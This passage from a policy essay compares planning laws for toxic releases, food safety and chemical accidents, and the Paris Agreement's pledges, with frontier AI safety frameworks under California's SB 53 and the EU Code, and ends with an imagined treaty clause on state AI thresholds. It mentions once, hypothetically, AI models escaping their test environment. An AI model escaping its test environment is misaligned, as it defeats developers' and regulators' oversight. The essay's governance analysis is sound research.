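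Some of the reported reduction in pollution may not have happened. A plant could stop reporting a chemical once its use of that chemical fell below a legal threshold, and analysts usually then counted its releases of the chemical as zero. Stavins and Miller give the example of a plant that releases 500 pounds each of two chemicals. The next year, it reports releasing 495 pounds of the first, and its use of the second falls just below the threshold, so it doesn't report that one. Its reported total falls from 1,000 pounds to 495, although its true total may be 995.

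In Massachusetts, this effect could account for up to 40 per cent of the apparent decline. It would inflate Bennear's result only if plants under planning laws fell below the threshold more often than other plants. That is plausible, since falling below it spared them more paperwork.

Although the Massachusetts law did not require facilities to follow their plans, it worked, probably because using fewer chemicals often saves money. Coglianese and Lazer cite a survey in which about 80 per cent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. AI developers have a similar interest in some safeguards, such as protecting model weights from theft. They have much less interest in delaying a profitable model, so an AI law that relied on planning alone would probably achieve less than the Massachusetts law did.

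The 30 per cent figure does not show whether the effect lasted. A planning law that relies on savings will probably achieve less over time, because firms usually make the cheapest improvements first. AI models change much faster than factories, which gives developers new risks to plan for but also makes old plans obsolete sooner.

### Food safety plans

Unlike the Massachusetts law, food safety laws require firms to follow their plans. The standard method is hazard analysis and critical control points, or HACCP. A food processor maps its production, finds the points where it can control a hazard, and sets a limit for each, such as a minimum cooking temperature. It then monitors those points, corrects any failure and keeps records for inspectors.

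The American food regulator's rule *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point* (FDA, 2001) extended this method to fruit and vegetable juice. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration’s Final Juice HACCP Rule*, estimated that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 juice-related illnesses a year. They used national records of foodborne illness from 1998 to 2008, which cover about three years before the rule and nearly eight after it. They subtracted the change in a comparison group that the rule did not affect, so that a general improvement in food safety would not count as an effect of the rule. As with toxic releases, an annual average cannot show whether the benefit grew or faded.

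But the juice rule also required processors to cut harmful microbes by a factor of 100,000, which Food Safety Magazine's *Recent FDA Juice HACCP Regulations* calls the "5-log performance standard". Firms could choose how to meet it. Minor and Parrett's estimate therefore covers both planning and a common numerical standard, while SB 53 requires only planning.

Food safety plans worked less well at first where inspectors could not assess them. Coglianese and Lazer report that most fish processors still had plans that did not comply three years after the rules began to apply to them. Inspectors came once a year and usually examined a single product line. In about half of the visits that line was not running, so they had to rely on the firm's own records.

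The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors at every meat and poultry plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its safety plan, not whether the plan was well designed. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought they might need up to five more years to review all the plans. AI regulators could easily end up in the same position, but the EU's AI Office has only a few frontier developers to review, while the Department had thousands of plants.

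### Publishing without planning

The Toxics Release Inventory is a test of a duty to publish alone, because the federal law behind it set no targets and required no plans to cut pollution. Reported releases of more than 300 chemicals have fallen by over 45 per cent since Congress created the inventory in 1986. According to Coglianese and Nash, some managers were shocked to find their companies at or near the top of the list of polluters, and began to set goals and monitor progress. They could see where they ranked because every plant reported in pounds.

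The national decline has no comparison group, so other laws or changes in industry could explain much of it. Stavins and Miller's project included a more careful test, using data on chlorine plants from 1976 to 2001. Plants that had to report their releases were no more likely than other plants to adopt a cleaner technology, or to close if they used an older one. Environmental rules for the industries that bought chlorine had more effect, because they reduced demand for chlorine and led older plants to close.

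A duty to publish may work best on problems that managers can fix cheaply. In a survey Speir describes, factory managers mostly reported improvements in areas they controlled directly, such as recycling, energy use and spills. Larger cuts in air and water pollution tended to need investment from head office. The survey recorded only managers' impressions, but AI developers have similarly added risks and reports to their frameworks more readily than they have kept rules that could stop a model.

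### Which conditions the AI laws meet

These older laws differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of a single feature. They still suggest conditions that help self-written plans change conduct, and the AI laws meet only some of them.

| Condition | Older laws | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable outcome | Pounds of toxic releases; microbes and illnesses from juice | No | Partly: tiers measure what a model can do, not harm |
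| Officials who can judge the plan | Too few in the early years of food safety plans | No office has this job | Yes, but the AI Office has little record so far |
| Approval before the firm uses the plan | Certified planners in Massachusetts; government approval for Canadian fish processors | No | No |
| Public comparison | Strong for toxic releases | Partly: frameworks are public but use different thresholds | Little, because most documents are confidential |
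| Duty to follow the plan | Absent in Massachusetts, present in food safety | Yes | Indirect |
| Penalties | Most important where a plan costs the firm more than it saves | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |

The case for requiring regulators to approve plans is mostly theoretical. Coglianese and Lazer argue that involving the regulator early helps when it is hard to specify in advance what makes a plan acceptable, and that approval becomes impractical when there are too many sites. Both points favour requiring approval for frontier AI, where good practice is unsettled and there are few developers. Coglianese and Crum suggest approval as one possible response to a poor safety record. On that basis, a regulator could require it for a developer whose models had escaped their test environment.

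Food safety law also prohibits a meat processor from shipping contaminated food, even if it has a safety plan, whereas SB 53 sets no penalty for the harm itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026) objects that no law requires developers' safety practices to address the risks adequately. This criticism is fair to the state laws but less fair to the EU Code, which has a rule against unacceptable risks.

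Honest records matter under all these laws. Coglianese and Lazer cite a critic of food safety plans who warned that firms had little reason not to falsify records if whistleblowers had no protection. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers at AI developers, but New York's RAISE Act does not, as CSIS points out.

Better checks may at first increase the number of problems companies report. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of state pollution programmes, notes that closer monitoring could either raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. A rise in reported AI incidents after a law takes effect could likewise reflect more honest reporting rather than more dangerous models.

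### Measuring a catastrophe that has not happened

Coglianese and Lazer recommend management-based regulation for risks that are hard to measure, but researchers can most easily show that it works when they can count the outcomes. The successes with toxic releases and juice may therefore be weak evidence of how well planning prevents rare disasters.

Chemical accidents are a closer parallel to catastrophic AI risk. After a leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, American regulators began requiring chemical facilities to analyse what could go wrong and write plans to prevent it. The workplace safety agency's rule covers more than 25,000 facilities and requires a compliance audit every three years. The Environmental Protection Agency can also inspect facilities without warning to see whether they follow their plans. These laws have stronger checks than SB 53.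 Yet in 2007 Speir considered it an open question whether the Agency's programme had affected performance.

Good procedures do not guarantee fewer accidents either. Coglianese and Nash cite a study which found that British facilities with formal environmental management systems kept better records and trained their workers better than similar facilities, but had no fewer accidents. Other studies they review linked such systems to lower pollution, although firms that adopt them may already be more committed to improving.

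A decade without an AI catastrophe would be weak evidence that a safety law had worked. Suppose that each of five developers independently has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that a law halves this risk. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe would rise from about 61 per cent to 78 per cent, so such a decade would be likely either way. SB 53 is also harder to evaluate because it covers nearly all the leading American developers at once, whereas Bennear could compare thousands of plants inside and outside the planning states.

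Regulators could instead measure something that comes before the harm, as the juice standard did with microbes. For example, they could require a model's filters to block a set share of attempts to get help with a weapon. xAI's former limit on answers to restricted questions was a similar measure. But food scientists know far more about how microbes cause illness than anyone knows about how a filter's success rate affects the chance of a catastrophe.

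Stavins and Miller conclude that planning laws are most likely to work when better management reliably reduces the risk. Judging by OpenAI's incidents in 2026, better management probably does reliably reduce AI security risks. It is much less certain to reduce the risk of misalignment, because a developer can plan carefully and still not know how to make a model safe.

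## How company frameworks differ from states' treaty pledges

The factories, food processors and AI developers discussed so far all answer to a government. Under an AI treaty with a hybrid design, governments would write the frameworks themselves, and no higher authority could fine them for ignoring one. This is the most obvious reason to doubt that evidence about companies applies to states. Other differences matter too, and some favour the treaty.

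### Enforcement and exit

California's attorney general can subpoena a developer, and the European Commission can fine one. The Paris Agreement has only a compliance committee, which is "non-adversarial and non-punitive" according to the treaty secretariat's update, *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (UNFCCC, 2026). In 2025 the committee opened 208 cases over missing pledges and progress reports. C2ES, an American climate policy organisation, counted roughly 59 cases still pending in August 2026.

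Twelve of the states that owed documents had not answered any of PAICC's letters by July 2026. The committee's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026) says that members disagreed about whether to name these states and postponed the decision. The committee can consider serious and persistent flaws in a state's reports only if that state consents.

The lack of penalties makes a treaty weaker than SB 53 or the EU's rules on general-purpose models, but it is uncertain how much weaker. No regulator had announced a penalty under either by early December 2026, so the company record shows only how developers behave under the threat of fines. The committee's letters may have had some effect, since 75 new pledges arrived between its meetings in October 2025 and March 2026, but the annual climate summit fell in the same period and may have been the main reason.

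A state can also leave a treaty more easily than a developer can escape a law. The Paris Agreement requires only a year's notice, and the United States has now left it twice, whereas a developer can escape the EU's rules only by giving up its European customers. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), from a research group that assesses governments' climate policies, estimates that removing the American targets adds 0.06 to 0.07°C to projected warming. An American or Chinese exit would weaken an AI treaty far more, because most of the leading developers are in those two countries.

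The American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement also weakens the argument that a hybrid design attracts reluctant states, because the United States left even though it could have stayed with a very modest pledge.

### Speed, numbers and rivalry

Companies can rewrite their frameworks within weeks, as Anthropic did repeatedly in 2026. Governments submit pledges under the Paris Agreement in five-year rounds, and the next ones are due in February 2030. A slow cycle could make commitments under an AI treaty more durable, because a government could not rewrite its threshold in the week that a national champion finished a dangerous model. This would work only if the treaty prohibited governments from weakening their commitments between rounds.

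Slow cycles also make pledges go out of date. A state that had set five-year AI thresholds in December 2021 would have done so almost a year before ChatGPT appeared. States can strengthen a climate pledge early, but few do. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2025), only 13 countries, with less than 1 per cent of global emissions, had updated their 2030 targets by September 2025.

Countries can also change their policies while the text stays the same. Climate Action Tracker says Canada, New Zealand and the United States are rolling back climate action, and Canada and New Zealand have done so without leaving the treaty.

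The Paris Agreement has nearly 200 parties, so a small emitter can reason that its own cuts make no difference, and reviewing everyone takes years. By July 2026, only 49 states had taken part in the sessions where governments question one another about their progress, and the committee expected 108 to be still waiting after the November session. An AI treaty could start with the few states that host frontier developers. Reviewers could then examine each state closely, but any one state's refusal could ruin the agreement, so the number of parties matters less than it first seems.

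Military rivalry gives states more reason than companies to keep a dangerous model in use and to hide what it can do. A company that falls behind loses customers, but a state may fear losing a war. A government could use a national security exception, like the one in SB 53, to withhold almost everything about a military system.

Rivals who fear each other's weapons have a reason to limit their own in exchange for limits on the other side's. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of land-based missiles and to allow inspections. The treaty set the same limit for both sides. Neither would probably have given up its missiles if the other could choose what to promise in return, so the treaty is better evidence for common thresholds than for ones each company sets itself.

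### Pressure at home and control over developers

Companies face pressure from their own staff and investors. Employees can resign or report a breach, and a company that sells shares has to disclose important facts. Anthropic, for example, told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. Staff in a government weapons programme have fewer options, since they could go to prison for revealing a skipped test.

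Governments answer to voters and courts. Few people are likely to vote on the basis of a test threshold, but courts can force a government to defend its policies. A photograph in Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* shows supporters of Canada's first federal youth climate trial rallying in Vancouver in October 2026. This kind of pressure is strong in some countries and almost absent in others. A democracy might therefore worry that its courts would hold it to an AI pledge that a rival could ignore.

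Other governments can also use criticism, trade measures or offers of help to press a state to keep its treaty pledges. A company's competitors have fewer such tools, and they may benefit if the company breaks a promise and loses customers' trust.

Companies can carry out their promises more easily than governments can, because they control their own models. If Anthropic's executives decide to hold a model back, they can do so. A government has to pass a law, hire people who understand the technology and make developers obey. It can fail at any of these steps despite a sincere effort, and a government that made no effort can claim that it tried.

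However, if a state turns its pledge into domestic law, developers cannot change the rules themselves, as they can with their own frameworks. If the state had set the threshold in the California example, the developer could not have raised it to release its model without a filter. This is the most important advantage a treaty can have over company frameworks.

The last difference is that AI pledges are harder to measure than emissions pledges, so the Paris Agreement makes an AI treaty look easier to check than it would be. Emissions have a common unit, so anyone can compare a pledge with the result, though the figures are uncertain. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimated global emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes, give or take 5.5 billion, in a summary reprinted as Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). AI thresholds such as "meaningful help" to a novice have no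 unit, so reviewers would struggle to say which of two states had the stricter threshold, as they already do with companies. States could measure computing power instead, but it is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

### What the Paris pledges have achieved

States were slower than companies to publish. Their 2035 climate pledges and the Seoul companies' frameworks happened to be due on the same day, 10 February 2025. Dunne (2025) reported in *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges* that only 13 of the 195 parties met the deadline. A month later, METR counted frameworks from 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories. A national climate plan takes more work than a safety framework, but only the states had a binding duty to publish.

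Most states eventually published new pledges. By 9 November 2026, 163 had done so, according to the COP 31 Presidency's *DRAFT TEXT* (2026), a proposed decision for that month's climate summit in Antalya. The treaty has thus been fairly good at getting states to publish pledges, if one allows for a delay of more than a year.

It is less clear that the pledges have become stronger. UN Climate Change, the treaty's secretariat, examined 154 pledges and found that they would cut emissions by 6 per cent between 2019 and 2035, or 9 per cent if states also met the targets that depend on conditions such as foreign aid. Scientists say a cut of roughly 60 per cent is needed to limit warming to 1.5°C (Hürriyet Daily News). UNEP, which measures from 2025, expects a cut of 11 to 15 per cent by 2035, but 45 per cent is needed to keep any overshoot of 1.5°C as small as possible (Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026)).

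The table shows how much warming two groups project by 2100. UNEP's figures come from its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) and, for 2026, from Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026).

| Projection | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UNEP: states carry out their pledges | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.6°C |
| UNEP: current policies continue | 2.8°C | 2.8°C |
| Climate Action Tracker: states meet their 2030 and 2035 targets | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
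| Climate Action Tracker: current policies continue | 2.6°C | 2.7°C |

UNEP's projection for the pledges got worse partly because of the American withdrawal, which UNEP had expected to add about 0.1°C. The small rise in Climate Action Tracker's figure for current policies is mostly due to better data. Neither group shows the latest round of pledges making much difference, and Climate Action Tracker concludes that collective climate action has "essentially stalled for five consecutive years".

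Many states are also likely to miss their targets. *Emissions Gap Report 2025*, Kizhakedath's summary of UNEP's findings, reports that existing policies would probably be enough for seven members of the G20 group of large economies to meet their 2030 pledges. Nine others were off track or uncertain. Together the G20 would emit about 2 billion tonnes more than they had pledged, or up to 4 billion if cuts beyond some countries' targets are not counted against the others' shortfalls. The difference between those two figures suggests that some governments pledged much less than they were going to do anyway. As Downs and colleagues warned, good compliance may then be weak evidence that pledges constrain behaviour.

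The case for the Paris Agreement is strongest over a longer period. The Antalya draft credits it with "significant collective progress", as projected warming has fallen from more than 4°C before the treaty to about 2.6°C if states carry out their plans. Emissions grew by 0.8 per cent a year over the past decade, down from 1.7 per cent before, and UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. But the 4°C figure comes from only some of the earlier projections, and solar and wind power spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted. Nobody can say how much governments would have done without the treaty.

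The Antalya summit also showed how hard it is to tighten a treaty that works by consensus. The draft would have asked states to strengthen their pledges before the next collective review, but the talks ended without agreement on the overall pact (Carbon Brief's *COP31*, 2026). According to Chatterjee and Kung's *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), states also could not agree on guidance about what features pledges should have, so the question moved to the next session.

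### Does a weak result for companies imply a weaker one for states?

A pessimist could argue that leading developers weakened important commitments in SB 53's first year despite the threat of fines, so a treaty that imposed similar duties without fines would constrain states even less.

This argument is right about durability, but the reason is that SB 53 lets developers weaken their frameworks, not that its fines were too small. A treaty that let states weaken their pledges would have the same problem, even if an international court could fully enforce it.

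The argument is weaker on adherence, because no regulator has yet ruled on whether a developer broke its framework. It also depends on the assumption that a treaty has no substitute for the fines.

One possible replacement is reciprocity, in which each state holds back because the others do. Suppose two states each gain 3 units a year while both restrain AI development and 1 unit while both race, but a state that cheats by racing alone gains 5. If the other state notices after a year and starts racing too, the cheat has gained 2 units more than it would have under mutual restraint, but it then loses 2 units a year by the same measure, so its extra gain is gone within another year. If the other state takes five years to notice, the cheat gains 10 extra units, which take another five years to cancel out. By then the cheat might have a lead that the other state could never close.

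Reciprocity depends on detecting cheating quickly, which is hard when thresholds are vague and the most important models are secret. If states set their own thresholds, each must also judge whether its rival's promise is equivalent to its own. Companies have tried a form of reciprocity through clauses on rivals' conduct, but these clauses only let a company relax its own safeguards and do not reward rivals for keeping theirs. Companies that agreed with each other to hold back products might also break competition law, an obstacle that governments making a treaty would not face.

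Tightening standards over successive rounds could also make up for a weak start. The Paris Agreement was designed to work this way, but its latest round is discouraging. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, tightened its limits several times. But like the missile treaty, it set common limits, so the parties had specific numbers to lower.

A third reply is that states have more to lose from a catastrophe. A company can lose no more than it is worth, however many people die, while a government would face the deaths of its citizens and the collapse of its economy, so it might choose a stricter threshold than a developer would. This is a good reason to expect some restraint from states even without penalties. However, a government that fears defeat by a rival may accept the risk, and part of the harm would fall on other countries.

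The pessimist's conclusion is therefore probably right for states that publish a pledge but impose no rules on their developers. It is much weaker if a state turns the pledge into domestic law, because its developers would then face an enforceable threshold they did not write.

### An imagined treaty clause

Suppose that a treaty adapts SB 53's duties to states in these words:

> Each party shall publish a framework setting the thresholds at which developers in its territory must apply safeguards, and shall carry it out. A party that materially changes its framework shall publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

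Suppose two rival states, A and B, join the treaty. A's framework requires a filter on any model that gives a novice meaningful help in making a known pathogen. Two years later, A's leading developer has such a model but no working filter. A's government raises the threshold so that the framework requires a filter only on models that can help an expert create an entirely new pathogen. The developer releases the model the next day. Four weeks later, the government publishes the new text and explains that B's models already give novices the same help.

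State A has complied with the clause, just as the developer in the California example complied with SB 53. The two cases differ when someone breaks the rules.

| Event | Developer under SB 53 | State under the imagined clause |
|---|---|---|
| It weakens the threshold and gives an honest reason | Lawful | Lawful |
| It gives a reason that it knows is false | Illegal, and the attorney general can investigate | Probably a breach, but nobody can demand the evidence |
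| It never publishes the change | A fine of up to $1 million | A letter from a committee, if the treaty has one |
| It keeps the threshold, but a model is released without the filter | A fine of up to $1 million | Perhaps no breach, if the state tried to make the developer comply |

State B can respond by questioning A at the next review, disputing A's claim about B's models, or restricting trade. The easiest response is to weaken its threshold to match A's, which would help make A's excuse true even if it was false when A gave it.

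B could have discouraged this by writing in its own framework that its threshold would apply only as long as A kept an equivalent one. A would then have known that weakening its threshold would free B from its own. But if A's government went ahead anyway, B's threshold would lapse as soon as A's was weakened.

A's legal system might matter more than anything B does. If A had written its threshold into a statute, the government would have needed a legislative vote to change it, and the developer would have had to keep the model off the market until the change passed. Opponents could have asked in public why the filter wasn't ready. If the threshold was only a ministry's policy, one minister could have changed it in an afternoon.

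The treaty could instead require 90 days' notice before a weaker threshold replaces the old one. Under that rule, the developer could not have released the model the next day, and B would have had time to object before deciding whether to follow. States would still choose their own thresholds, so reluctant governments would keep most of the freedom that attracted them.

The notice period should not apply to a state that makes its threshold stricter, since there is no reason to delay extra safeguards. But some revisions are stricter for one kind of model and more lenient for another, as xAI's June 2026 revision was. The parties would need a technical body to decide whether the notice period applied in such cases, and would have to give it access to information that both states might regard as military secrets.
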